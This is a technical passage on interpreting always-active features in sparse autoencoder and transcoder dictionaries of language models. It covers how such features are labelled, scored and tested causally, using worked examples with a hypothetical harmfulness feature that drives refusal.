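It is hard to find the rest of an always-active feature's group by looking for features that fire together, because such a feature fires together with every other feature. Bhalla and colleagues corrected for this with an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that separates each feature's overall firing rate from its direct links with other features. In a test on nine features for colours, days and temperature, this method and conditional firing rates separated the groups most clearly. Correlating how strongly the features fired did not recover the groups.

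However, the Ising model uses only whether each feature fires. A feature that fires on 99% of tokens has almost no variation that could link it to other features, so the correction keeps it from distorting the groups but can't show which group it belongs to.

### GPT-2 and a transcoder

Before Sun and colleagues' work, Gao and colleagues manually examined the densest features in several dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The same four features kept appearing, though the dictionaries differed in size and other training choices.

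| What the feature tracks | Approximate firing frequency |
|---|---|
| Later positions in the text | 40% |
| Earlier positions, except the first | 35% |
| The first token | 30% |
| Repetitive text, such as lists of dates | 20% |

None of these features is always active, but the first two might always be active in another kind of dictionary. Gao and colleagues thought both would fire more often if the TopK rule didn't set their weaker activations to zero. Their texts were only 64 tokens long, so "later" means later in a short passage.

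The first-token feature shows how strong and weak activations of the same feature can differ. Its most common activation value is between 14.6 and 14.8, and these large values always occur on the first token. Most of its firings are much weaker, occur elsewhere and have no clear pattern. Gao and colleagues suspected that these weak firings come from interference, where other components of the activations happen to overlap slightly with the first-token direction. A researcher who looked only at the strongest examples would give the feature a label that is correct for those examples but doesn't describe most of its firings.

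The first-token and repetition features also had opposite partners, which fired less often and seemed uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues regarded the partners as a training failure, in which one feature exists to cancel the other's mistaken activations. Sun and colleagues treat such pairs as two halves of a real quantity. Each explanation could be right for different pairs. A partner that only cancels mistakes should fire when the main feature's contribution is wrong, whereas one that is half of a signed quantity should fire only when the main feature is inactive. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that paired features never fire together, which supports the second explanation for the pairs in that study.

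Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the ten densest features in a much larger dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for a Claude Haiku model. Each feature in such a transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of several layers. Anthropic had plausible interpretations for six of the ten, including features for content words, newlines, commas, places where a sentence is unlikely to end, and places where a sentence or clause could end.

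These interpretations are informal, and Anthropic asked readers to treat them like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The existence of such features is more surprising, because larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrower ones. A dictionary with 30 million features could have replaced a general comma feature with many specific ones. Since it didn't, Anthropic suspects that all ten features have some interpretable role.

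Anthropic found no antipodal pairs among the always-active features. The features for content words, newlines and commas had similar decoder directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.5. The two features about sentence endings are nearly opposite in meaning, but their cosine similarity was only −0.14.

This is consistent with the results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because the two kinds of dictionary solve different problems. An SAE has to reconstruct its own input. If a signed quantity s lies along direction d, the SAE must add a vector along d when s is positive and along −d when s is negative, so the decoder directions have to be opposite.

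A transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's output, which can be different for positive and negative s. Suppose the MLP writes su when s is positive and |s|v when s is negative. The transcoder then needs two features with opposite encoder directions and with decoder directions u and v. If u and v are perpendicular, their cosine is 0. If the MLP computes the absolute value of s, u and v are the same and their cosine is 1. The decoder directions are opposite only if the MLP's output also reverses when s changes sign.

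Anthropic compared only the decoder directions, while Sun and colleagues' score also includes the encoders. Anthropic's comparison could therefore have missed pairs of the transcoder's features that read opposite ends of one quantity. Comparing the encoders of features that read from the same layer would test this.

### Testing a label on other documents

A label proposed for a feature may not apply outside the text that suggested it. The dense features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that stay active over long stretches of text show this especially clearly. They seem to follow the text's topic, but the topic each one follows changes between documents. In one document, feature 7541 in layer 12 fires on facts about a casino, while its opposite partner fires on the search for a buyer. In another, feature 7541 fires on healthcare and its partner on a press conference.

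Sun and colleagues looked for such features by comparing the average length of a run of firings with the length expected if firings were independent, which is 1/(1 − p) for a feature that fires on a fraction p of tokens. The expected length is 1.4 tokens for a feature that fires on 30% of tokens and 33 for one that fires on 97%, so an always-active feature would have long runs even by chance. Runs of tokens on which the feature fires above its median strength are more informative, because their average length by chance would be two tokens.

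Sun and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, to explain feature 7541 from five examples at a time, taken either from one document or from several.

| Examples from one document | Examples from several documents |
|---|---|
| "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series" | "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts" |
| "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music" | "Describing a state of being in control, leading, or advancing" |
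| "Trauma and its impact on mental health, particularly in children" | "References to negative or undesirable actions/events/concepts" |

Neither column's labels would help a researcher predict how strong the feature will be in a new document. Those in the left column are specific, but they can't all describe the same feature, and those in the right column are vague enough to fit a lot of text.

Sun and colleagues propose that such features bind to whatever idea is central in the current document, so their meaning changes with the context. They acknowledge that the feature may instead have one abstract meaning that is hard to put into words, or that the explanations from single documents may be too specific, which can happen with any feature. Steering experiments, in which they changed the pair's value while the model was writing, give some support to their proposal.

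Labels can also be too narrow if the collection of examples is narrow. In the same *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic describes features that seemed to be specifically about making bombs, based on their strongest examples in an open-source data set. When the team wrote more varied prompts, one feature reached 89% of its previous maximum on "How to make a bomb" but 115% on a line containing the username "bombayrocks". These features weren't selected for being dense. An always-active feature has even more contexts in which its label could fail, so its examples need to come from many documents and several kinds of text.

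The examples should also cover the full range of strengths. Smith and colleagues used this procedure to score labels:

1. They showed a language model passages with the strongest activations, passages from each quantile of strength and passages where the feature didn't fire, and asked for an explanation.
2. They gave the model the explanation and new passages without their activations.
3. The model estimated the strength of the most active token in each passage, in bands.
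4. The score was the Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual bands.

An always-active feature fires in almost every passage, so the passages where it fires most weakly have to stand in for ones where it doesn't fire. The last two steps are important because a test of firing alone is too easy. For a feature that fires on 97% of tokens, the label "any text" has perfect recall and 97% precision.

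Gao and colleagues observed this effect with explanations made from patterns of tokens. In a dictionary with 2,048 features and k = 512, the average feature fires on 25% of tokens, and many fire far more often. The features were easy to explain on average, because an explanation that matches almost everything scores well when it is judged only on predicting whether the feature fires.

### Why average scores hide dense features

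Researchers often report a dictionary's average interpretability score, with every feature counting equally. Dense features have almost no effect on this average because there are so few of them. Weighting each feature by its firing frequency gives

S = Σ p_i s_i / Σ p_i

where s_i is the feature's score and p_i its frequency. This is the average score of the features active on a token, rather than of the features in the dictionary.

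Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 features that each fire on 0.5% of tokens and score 0.8 for interpretability, plus 100 dense features that each fire on 40% of tokens and score 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.80. On a typical token, 80 of the sparse features and 40 of the dense ones are active, so the average weighted by how often features fire is (80 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.1)/120, or 0.57. One third of the active features are nearly uninterpretable, but they barely affect the ordinary average.

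Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages and give a more extreme example, a dictionary in which a small fraction of the features reconstruct the activations completely and all the others respond to specific pairs of adjacent tokens. For a model like Gemma 2 9B, with 3,584 dimensions, about 3% of a dictionary of 131,000 features would be enough for the reconstruction. If those features scored 0 and the others scored 1, the ordinary average would be 0.97, even though the interpretable features would contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

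The weighted average can still hide a few always-active features. If the 100 dense features in the first example were replaced by 10 that fire on 97% of tokens and also score 0.1, the weighted average would be 0.72. Someone studying always-active features should therefore report scores by frequency band, with a separate band above 90%.

Smith and colleagues found that features in layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B were less interpretable the more often they were active, at every level of sparsity tested. Unweighted average interpretability showed no clear pattern between types of dictionary, but the weighted average fell for nearly all types as L0 increased.

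These scores depend partly on the text given to the language model. A feature that tracks distance from the start of a document may have a simple meaning, but a short passage doesn't show where in the document it came from. The model would have difficulty identifying the pattern or using it to predict activation strengths, so the feature would get a low score. A low score is therefore a reason to run the position and direction checks, which don't depend on a written explanation.

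## Testing whether the feature is a causal unit

The usual way to test whether a feature is a mechanistic unit is to set it to zero and measure the change in the model's output. This is a poor test of an always-active feature because its value is almost never zero when the model runs normally. Better-designed experiments show that some dense directions affect the output, but not that individual dictionary features are the units. The main experiments on dense features were run on Gemma 2 2B and mostly cover features that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens.

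### What zeroing removes

Suppose an always-active feature has a strength of 11 on harmful requests and 9 on harmless ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Suppose also that each unit of strength adds 0.1 to a score for how likely the model is to refuse. Setting the feature to zero lowers the score by 1.1 on harmful requests and 0.9 on harmless ones. The average drop of 1.0 comes from removing the feature's average strength of 10, which acts as a constant on every request. Only the 0.2 difference between the two drops depends on whether the request is harmful.

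Removing the constant also disturbs the rest of the activation vector, because the model divides the vector by its length before using it. If the other components have a combined length of 20 and are perpendicular to the feature, zeroing the feature on a harmful request shortens the vector from 22.8 to 20. Every other component is 14% larger after the division. Lowering the feature from 11 to 10 makes them only 2% larger. Zeroing could therefore do a lot of damage even if no later layer responds to the feature's variation.

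Let f be the feature's activation on an input and g the amount by which some output changes per unit of f. To a first approximation, zeroing lowers the output by fg, and the average over inputs is

mean(fg) = mean(f) · mean(g) + Cov(f, g)

The first term depends on the feature's average strength. The second depends on whether the output is more sensitive to the feature when the feature is stronger. Replacing f with its mean instead of zero leaves only the second term.

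*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) splits the effect of zeroing in this way for features in four models. The covariance term was larger in 52% of estimates for GPT-2, 34% for Gemma 2 2B, 39% for Gemma 2 9B and 17% for Llama 3.1 8B (from only 23 estimates). These estimates aren't limited to always-active features, for which the constant should matter more. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If f has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the covariance term can match the first term, the product of the means, only if the standard deviation of g is at least five times the size of its mean.

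Zeroing can still be a rough test of whether the model needs anything along a direction, though it may need only the constant. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, used zeroing this way, partly because the versions of mean replacement it tried often failed to distinguish between groups of heads.

### Replacing, swapping and steering

The table compares zeroing with three smaller changes to the same feature.

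| Change | Harmful request | Harmless request | Change in refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 11 → 0 | 9 → 0 | −1.1 and −0.9 |
| Replace with the mean | 11 → 10 | 9 → 10 | −0.1 and +0.1 |
| Swap between the two requests | 11 → 9 | 9 → 11 | −0.2 and +0.2 |
| Add one unit | 11 → 12 | 9 → 10 | +0.1 and +0.1 |

Replacing the activation with its mean keeps its constant part and removes its variation. The effects on harmful and harmless requests have opposite signs and average to zero, so the researcher has to report them separately. The mean should come from inputs outside the test set. If the feature also tracks position in the text, the researcher should use the mean for each position, or the test will remove information about position along with information about harm. For an antipodal pair, the researcher should replace the signed difference between the two features, because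 replacing only one of them would also shift the total on tokens where the other is active.

A swap replaces the feature's value on one input with its value on a matched input that has the other label. The inputs might be "How do I get into my neighbour's phone?" and "How do I get into my own phone?", which share a format and most of their wording. If the feature carries the model's information about harm, the swap should make later layers process the first request more like a harmless one and the second more like a harmful one. Swapping values between two harmful requests is a control, since it changes the feature's value without changing the label.

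RAVEL, a test of factual knowledge, uses such swaps. In the example from *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, the researcher takes features from a prompt about Tokyo and puts them into a prompt about Paris. The model should then say that Paris is in Japan but still give the original answers about its language and continent. The paper searched automatically for a small set of features that could make such swaps across thousands of prompts about cities. In Gemma 2 2B, the search selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features, depending on the type of dictionary. A single swap probably needs far fewer, because different cities activate different features, but the test doesn't depend on one feature being enough.

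Steering either adds a chosen amount to the feature or sets it to a chosen value. For a feature with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, about 90% of values lie between 6.7 and 13.3, so steering to 30 would show what the model does with a value it never normally receives. Small steps in both directions show whether the effect grows steadily. Setting this feature to 12 would raise it on most inputs but lower it on those where it is already above 12, so Duan added a fixed amount instead.

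A feature's effect can also change in kind as steering gets stronger. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered features labelled as AI self-disclaimers based on the text that activated them most. At some strengths, the features instead produced a contemplative voice in Qwen3-1.7B and a collective "we" voice in Gemma 2 2B. The label therefore didn't describe what the features did across the range of steering strengths.

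All of these tests need a baseline that includes the dictionary's reconstruction error. Comparing an edited reconstruction with the original activation mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* avoids this by comparing two reconstructions that differ only in the edited feature. Adding the original error back to the edited reconstruction also separates the two effects.

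### Controls for size, specificity and context

A control should change the activation vector by the same amount as the test does. Zeroing an equal number of random features doesn't achieve this. An ordinary feature that fires on 0.5% of tokens with a strength of 3 contributes only 0.015 per token on average, compared with 10 for the always-active feature in the example. Zeroing the always-active feature would look more damaging simply because it removes more.

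*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matches each feature with a control whose mean strength, when active, is within a factor of two. For an always-active feature, the control should also match how often the feature is active. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction can show whether any disturbance this large would have the same effect. Other dense features are a stricter control because they also lie along directions in which the activations are large.

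The researcher should then measure outputs that the concept shouldn't affect. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets three conditions for features that seem to detect ungrammatical sentences. Removing the features should make ungrammatical sentences more likely, leave the probability of grammatical ones nearly unchanged, and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. For harmfulness, the equivalent check is whether the intervention changes refusals of harmful requests without changing the model's grammar, factual answers or ability to follow ordinary instructions.

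A feature may have a causal role even if changing it alone has no detectable effect, because other features may compensate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three nearly perpendicular features that could substitute for one another. Suppressing one left unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength turned the answers into placeholder text.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the test at many tokens in many texts. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) notes that researchers almost always intervene at the token where a feature is strongest. The paper compared matching features in two dictionaries for the same model and found that most of the apparent difference between their effects came from measuring them at different tokens. Dropping special tokens, or dividing the effect by the size of the intervention, could reverse the sign of a comparison. An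 always-active feature can be tested at almost any token, and its strongest token is unlikely to be typical. A random sample of tokens, spread across the feature's range of strengths, would be more representative.

### The effect on output entropy

Sun and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a dense direction has a mechanistic role. They experimented on last-layer features in Gemma 2 2B whose directions can change the model's certainty by changing the length of the activation vector.

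Suppose the component along such a direction is 40 and the rest of the vector has length 30, so the total length is 50. After the model divides by this length, the scores of two possible next tokens differ by 1.2, which gives them probabilities of 77% and 23%. Removing the component reduces the length to 30 and raises the difference to 2.0. The probabilities become 88% and 12%, and the entropy falls from 0.78 bits to 0.53. If the model still divided by 50, the probabilities would barely change.

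Sun and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation on 10,000 tokens of web text. They removed the information along each feature's decoder direction by setting the activation's component there to that of the decoder bias b_dec, and compared the change in entropy with the changes for 50 random features. Removing the information along feature 14325's direction had by far the largest effect, and it lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when they froze the normalization scale at its original value.

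Freezing the scale makes this more convincing than an ordinary ablation. A large disturbance could change the entropy in many ways, but if this explanation is right, most of the change should disappear when the length can no longer affect the result. Sun and colleagues also note that an earlier study of neurons found always-active entropy directions, so the mechanism may extend to the always-active range.

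The causal unit in this experiment is a direction, though, rather than a single feature. Feature 14325 forms an antipodal pair with feature 13748, and setting the component along their shared line to a constant removes what both of them encode. The replacement value, taken from b_dec, may also differ from the component's average. If the difference is large, part of the change in entropy comes from removing a constant. The strong correlation between the pair's signed value and the entropy suggests that the variation matters too, and replacing the component with its mean would test this directly. Some of the other features in the group had almost no effect on entropy, so a feature's alignment with these directions doesn't establish its role.

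### Steering towards the topic of a document

Sun and colleagues also steered the dense features in the middle layers that seem to follow a different topic in each document. For an antipodal pair, the procedure was:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a document and collected the phrases on which each feature fired for at least five tokens in a row.
2. The model continued the text without steering, and a second language model judged whether the continuation was more like the first feature's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
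3. They removed the component along both features and added one feature's direction at twice the strength it had shown in that document. They then repeated this for the other feature.
4. Among the continuations whose verdict changed, they counted the share that changed in the intended direction.

The analysis covered pairs in which at least one feature fired on more than 20% of tokens. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes were in the intended direction, compared with 76.5% for a pair in layer 12.

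They then tested how the verdicts changed when the judge saw phrases from other documents. For the 11 pairs that steered most successfully, the share of "unclear" verdicts ranged from 2% to 5% with phrases from the same document and from 53% to 80% with phrases from other documents. For features 7541 and 2009, the pair in the earlier casino and healthcare example, the share rose from 4% to 71%.

The steering result is causal because changing the direction changes what the model writes about. But the same change leads to different topics in different documents, so the direction doesn't represent a fixed topic. It may separate whichever two subjects are prominent in the current text. If one feature in such a pair predicted harmful requests, that might be because those prompts share a structure in which the harmful part is one of the two subjects. Setting the feature to the same value in another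 prompt wouldn't necessarily make the model treat that prompt as harmful.

The rise in unclear verdicts is weaker evidence than it appears, because a continuation of a document about a casino will resemble other phrases from that document more than phrases about healthcare, whichever feature the researchers steer. Running the same test on sparse features with known meanings would show how much of the rise comes from this resemblance. Steering along random directions, with phrases chosen in the same way, would show whether the effect is specific to dense pairs. The steering strength, twice the observed value, may also be outside the range the model normally receives.

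### Why a causal subspace doesn't identify a feature

As shown earlier, retraining a dictionary from a different random start can produce different features that span the same dense subspace. A causal effect of the subspace therefore doesn't establish which of these features, if any, is a variable the model itself uses.

Suppose the model computes two quantities, u and v. Its refusal score equals u, and v controls only the length of the answer. The dictionary has two always-active features in the plane of u and v. Feature A has decoder direction (0.8, 0.6), and feature B has decoder direction (−0.6, 0.8).

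| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| u, which controls refusal | 5 | 10 |
| v, which controls length | 10 | 10 |
| Feature A | 10 | 14 |
| Feature B | 5 | 2 |
| Rebuilt (u, v) | (5, 10) | (10, 10) |

On the harmful request, the features add 14 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (10, 10), so the reconstruction is exact. The reconstruction would also be exact under any other rotation of the two directions, as long as b_dec keeps both activations positive.

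Feature A predicts harmfulness and has a causal effect. Raising it by 1 raises the refusal score by 0.8, but it also raises v by 0.6, which changes the length of the answer. Lowering feature B by 1 also raises the refusal score, by 0.6. Neither feature is a quantity the model computes. The squares of their effects on refusal, 0.64 and 0.36, add up to 1, as they would for every rotation.

Testing only refusals would make A look like a mechanistic unit. Measuring length as well shows that it isn't one, and can help find the right direction. Raising A by 4 and lowering B by 3 moves u by 5 and leaves v unchanged. A researcher who has found a causal dense subspace can therefore steer along many directions within it to look for one that changes only the intended output. Such a direction may not exist. If later layers use u and v only in combination, the plane they span may be the smallest unit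 that makes sense.

### A feature as a handle

Someone who wants to control a model can reply that a feature can be useful without matching the correct axis or being one of the model's own variables. In the example, raising A does increase refusals, and a change in answer length may be an acceptable side effect. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can steer better than simple baselines, and treats their features as linear probes without known labels.

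That is a good reason to use the feature, but it doesn't show that the feature is a causal unit. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that steering a behaviour with a feature doesn't show that the feature implements the computation behind it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* also gives a reason not to infer a feature's effect from its predictive score. It found that estimates based on the model's gradients matched the direction of a feature's actual effect far more often than estimates based on a probe.

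A feature can be easy to steer with because it is not a separate unit. Khan and colleagues measured how much steering a feature needs before the model's refusal behaviour crosses a threshold. In their example, a feature whose decoder direction has many close neighbours needs much less steering than an isolated one. Their explanation is that steering is never perfectly targeted, so pushing along one direction also pushes along nearby ones. This makes the effect of steering with the crowded feature harder to attribute to that feature alone.

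### Whether a feature's effects repeat

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests features it selected for firing on at least 90% of a task's examples. It measures firing at the last token of the prompt, so these features may fire much less often in general text. The tasks include copying a word that followed an earlier phrase, looking up a label defined in the prompt, and completing a rule about invented words.

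Removing the selected features together lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary type, and always by more than removing the same number of other features with similar frequency and strength. In the label task, removing nine features from a TopK dictionary cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the matched controls left it at 93.6% on average. The gap was small in the copying task with a plain ReLU dictionary, where accuracy was 95.7% without the selected features and 98.3% without the controls. This is good evidence that the groups matter for the tasks, but it doesn't show that each feature is necessary.

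The paper then removes one feature at a time in many prompts and compares the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. If Δ_i is the list of changes in prompt i, the consistency over n prompts is

C = Σ cos(Δ_i, Δ_k) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts. A value near 1 means that removing the feature shifts the output in the same direction every time.

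Across the four tasks and three dictionary types, the paper made 239 feature selections. Removing the selected feature had effects along one consistent direction in only three cases, and effects confined to a few directions in another three. In 74 cases the effects were spread over many directions or unresolved, and the other 159 fitted none of the paper's categories. Removing a feature always changes the activation along the same decoder direction, so the variation in effects must arise in the later layers.

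However, this measure can miss a consistent effect. If a feature helps to copy a word, removing it should lower the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. These changes are in different directions, but both make the correct word less likely. A researcher testing a harmfulness feature should therefore define the expected effect for each prompt, such as a lower probability of refusing that request, before measuring it.

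The study also examined features linked to a city's country, selected without a frequency requirement. Depending on the dictionary type, 14% to 36% of those with enough data had effects confined, or nearly confined, to a few directions, but a single consistent direction was again rare. The two groups differ in task and selection method as well as frequency, so the study doesn't show whether frequency explains the difference in results.

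### Reading a feature's role from its weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) predict a feature's role without looking at any text that activates it. They multiply its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens it promotes, and by the next layer's attention weights to find how it affects information flow between positions. They then test the prediction by zeroing the feature on real text.

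In 16 sets of tests on layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing a feature that the weights linked to a coherent group of tokens changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, while removing a control feature changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. Removing a feature predicted to affect attention typically had 43 to 2,161 times the effect of removing a control when the feature influenced which tokens a position attends to, and 9 to 37 times when it influenced how much attention a position receives.

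The controls had decoder directions of nearly the same length and fired at the same position, but they were not matched on activation strength. Liu and Deng tested each selected feature where it was strongest, while the control may have been firing weakly. In Duan's sample from a Gemma 2 2B dictionary in the same suite, all decoder directions had the same length, so matching on length would not help equalize the size of the change. Part of the selected features' measured advantage could therefore come from removing a larger component.

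Zeroing an always-active feature at only one position can also distort attention, because attention weights depend only on the differences between positions' scores. Suppose each unit of the feature adds 0.1 to a position's score, and the feature is 11 at one position and 9 at another. If we ignore normalization and positional encoding, the average of 10 adds the same amount to both scores and has no effect. The difference of 2 multiplies the first position's weight relative to the second by 1.22. Zeroing the feature only at the first position cuts this relative weight to a third, mostly because it removes the average there but not at the second position. Replacing the feature with its average at the first position cuts the relative weight by only about 10%.

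The weights don't depend on how often a feature fires, so this method can suggest what to test for an always-active feature. But Liu and Deng selected features by weight rather than firing frequency, and their comparisons don't show whether the predictions work equally well for dense features.

### Predicting side effects

Duan tried to predict which features would be useful for steering before steering with them. He measured 300 features in each of four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B). For each feature, he added its decoder direction to the activation at the last token. He then recorded whether the output changed in a similar direction across contexts, and how many features in a later layer changed noticeably relative to the size of the effect on the output.

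Firing frequency was a weak predictor of consistency. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured consistency on features Duan held out from the fit. The broader set of predictors includes how crowded the decoder directions are, how often features fire together, and the direct effect on output scores.

| Model | Frequency alone | Broader set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.12 | 0.55 |
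| Pythia-70M | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.40 |

In Llama, the broader set also outperformed frequency, by an average of 0.45 across eight measures of steering behaviour. When Duan used the predictions to choose new features and steered them on fresh text, the features predicted to be cleaner had more consistent effects in GPT-2 and Pythia. In Llama, their effects were no more consistent, but they had fewer side effects, with 0.21 affected features per unit of effect compared with 0.28 for those predicted to be worse.

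These results provide little evidence about the most frequent features. Duan excluded features that fired almost everywhere, and the average frequency in his samples was between 0.9% and 1.7%. Frequency could predict poorly among such rare features and still matter for those that fire on more than 90% of tokens.

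## Deciding whether to keep, merge, filter or penalise these features

A researcher who finds an always-active feature can drop it from the analysis, merge it with other features, keep it with a label that claims less, or train a new dictionary with a penalty on frequent firing. For an existing dictionary, the safest choice is to keep the feature and report results with and without it, because dropping it can hide a real signal. A training penalty removes frequent features, but it is unclear whether the information they carried disappears or spreads across other features.

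### Filtering by frequency

The simplest filter excludes every feature that fires on more than a set share of tokens, such as 10%, before ranking the rest. It needs no labels, and it removes the features most likely to score well by chance or because of prompt length.

Filtering by frequency also removes real signals. In Gemma 2 2B, a 10% filter would discard dense features that track position and the pair that tracks output entropy. Of the alphabet features that Sun and colleagues found, it would discard the dense ones for single letters such as R but keep the one for "br", which has the same kind of function. A filter can also remove one half of an antipodal pair. If the two features fire on 55% and 40% of tokens, a 50% filter keeps only the second.

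Whether a filter catches an always-active feature also depends on the corpus. The invented feature B from the earlier table would pass a filter based on web text, even though it is always active on the chat prompts under study.

Reporting results at several cut-offs, chosen before looking at the scores, shows how much the results depend on the filter. The invented figures below are for a dictionary of 16,384 features ranked by how well they predict harmful requests.

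| Features allowed | Number left | Top feature's frequency | AUROC on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,384 | 97% | 0.88 |
| Below 90% | 16,380 | 35% | 0.85 |
| Below 50% | 16,371 | 35% | 0.85 |
| Below 10% | 16,290 | 3% | 0.66 |

Together, the rows show that the four always-active features add little, and that most of the loss comes from excluding features that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. A reader who saw only the first row might conclude that an always-active feature is the best predictor, and one who saw only the last might conclude that no feature predicts well. A further check is to train a probe on all the remaining features. If its score also falls sharply, the filter has removed information that the other features can't replace.

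Excluding a feature from a ranking leaves the dictionary unchanged. If a researcher has to remove an always-active feature from the dictionary itself, they can add the feature's average contribution to b_dec, which is equivalent to the mean replacement described earlier.

Researchers can also filter features by what they track. In a discussion of the harmful-intent study, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that using human understanding to exclude features from a probe is a fair test of interpretability. He gave the example of a classifier of short biographies that had learned to rely on gender. Researchers who know about this problem can remove the gender-related features without any labelled data on gender. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than he had expected. With this approach, researchers would remove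 an always-active feature because tests show that it tracks prompt length, regardless of how often it fires.

### Merging pairs and analysing the dense subspace

A researcher can replace the two activations of an antipodal pair with the signed difference described earlier. This also prevents a filter from keeping only one of the two features.

Antipodal pairs are rarely exact opposites. A pair with an antipodality score of 0.90 might have a cosine similarity of −0.95 both between its encoder directions and between its decoder directions. Merging that pair into one axis loses about 10% of the squared length of the second feature's contribution, because that part lies off the shared line. Merging also has little effect on an always-active feature, because a partner that never fires together with it can be active on only a few per cent of tokens.

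Merging was a mistake if the two features often fire together, or if the signed value predicts the concept worse than either feature does. For example, suppose the signed value is near zero on harmless requests, while on harmful ones it is far above zero half the time and far below zero the other half. Its AUROC is then 0.5, even though its absolute value separates the two classes perfectly.

A dictionary can also be trained to merge features. The summary of *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* in Hugging Face's *Daily Papers* gives the example of "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", which can share one signed feature, saving space in the dictionary.

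If several dense features have no clear partners, the dense subspace may be a better object of study than any of them. The procedure is:

1. Collect the decoder directions of all features above the cut-off.
2. Compute a set of perpendicular axes that span them.
3. Measure each activation vector's coordinates along those axes.
4. Train a probe on the coordinates and test it on new examples.
5. Repeat the procedure with a second dictionary and with control subspaces of the same dimension.

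The main advantage of merging these features into a subspace is stability. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that retraining preserves the subspace but not the individual features. Suppose a feature exactly tracks a quantity that separates harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.92. If retraining rotates the feature by 45° towards an unrelated quantity with the same variance, its AUROC falls to 0.84. A probe using both coordinates of the subspace would still reach 0.92.

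However, a probe with more coordinates can fit more, so a high score is weaker evidence. In the earlier example with 2,560 dimensions and class means 10 units apart, a probe on 25 random directions would reach an AUROC of 0.76. If the dense subspace does no better than control subspaces that contain as much of the activations' variance, there is no reason to single it out. A 25-dimensional subspace is also harder to describe in words than one feature.

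### Keeping the feature as a probe direction

A researcher can also keep the feature and describe it as a probe direction, meaning a direction whose strength predicts a label. "Feature 3071 is a probe direction for harmful requests" is a much weaker claim than "feature 3071 is the harmfulness feature". Keeping the feature under this description leaves the result available to anyone who wants to study it further.

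A feature described only as a predictor of a concept can be compared with a linear probe trained on the same labels. In the harmful-intent study, the trained probe did better than single features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that probes on dictionary features occasionally beat simpler methods on individual data sets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods didn't consistently improve the results. If a trained probe does better everywhere, including on unfamiliar prompts, the feature has little value as a detector.

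An always-active feature that predicts human labels less accurately than a probe may still be useful for understanding the model. A commenter on the study by Smith and colleagues pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one in the labels. A feature that tracks the model's concept could correlate at 0.98 with harmful intent as people define it and still predict the labels less accurately than a probe trained on them. The commenter suggested predicting the model's future behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. If an always-active feature predicts refusals better than a probe trained on harmfulness labels, the feature may be closer to what the model responds to.

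Another commenter said that in earlier experiments, directions from linear probes had classified well but hadn't worked for steering, whereas the difference between the two class means had worked well for both. Anyone who steers with an always-active feature should therefore compare the results with steering by the difference in means.

Marks counts a probe as a baseline from outside interpretability when someone uses it only as a classifier and never examines its direction. The same reasoning applies to an always-active feature. A good score shows that the feature works as a classifier, but describing what it responds to takes separate work.

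### Penalising frequency during training

The options so far work with a finished dictionary. Smith and colleagues instead changed the training objective, in the part of their study called *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. The ordinary L0 penalty depends only on the sum of the firing frequencies. Their replacement is

λ Σ p_i (1 + p_i/p₀)

where p_i is the feature's frequency in the current training batch and p₀ is the frequency at which the extra cost equals the ordinary one. Multiplying out gives

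λ (L0 + Σ p_i²/p₀)

For a fixed L0, the sum of squares is smallest when all features fire equally often, so the penalty now depends on how the frequencies are spread. The table lists the penalty, in units of λ, for the four arrangements of 16,384 features in the earlier example, all of which have an L0 of 100.

| Frequent features | L0 penalty | New penalty, p₀ = 0.1 | New penalty, p₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
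| None | 100 | 106 | 161 |
| 50 features at 50% | 100 | 228 | 1,384 |
| 10 features at 95% | 100 | 195 | 1,053 |
| 100 features at 100% | 100 | 1,100 | 10,100 |

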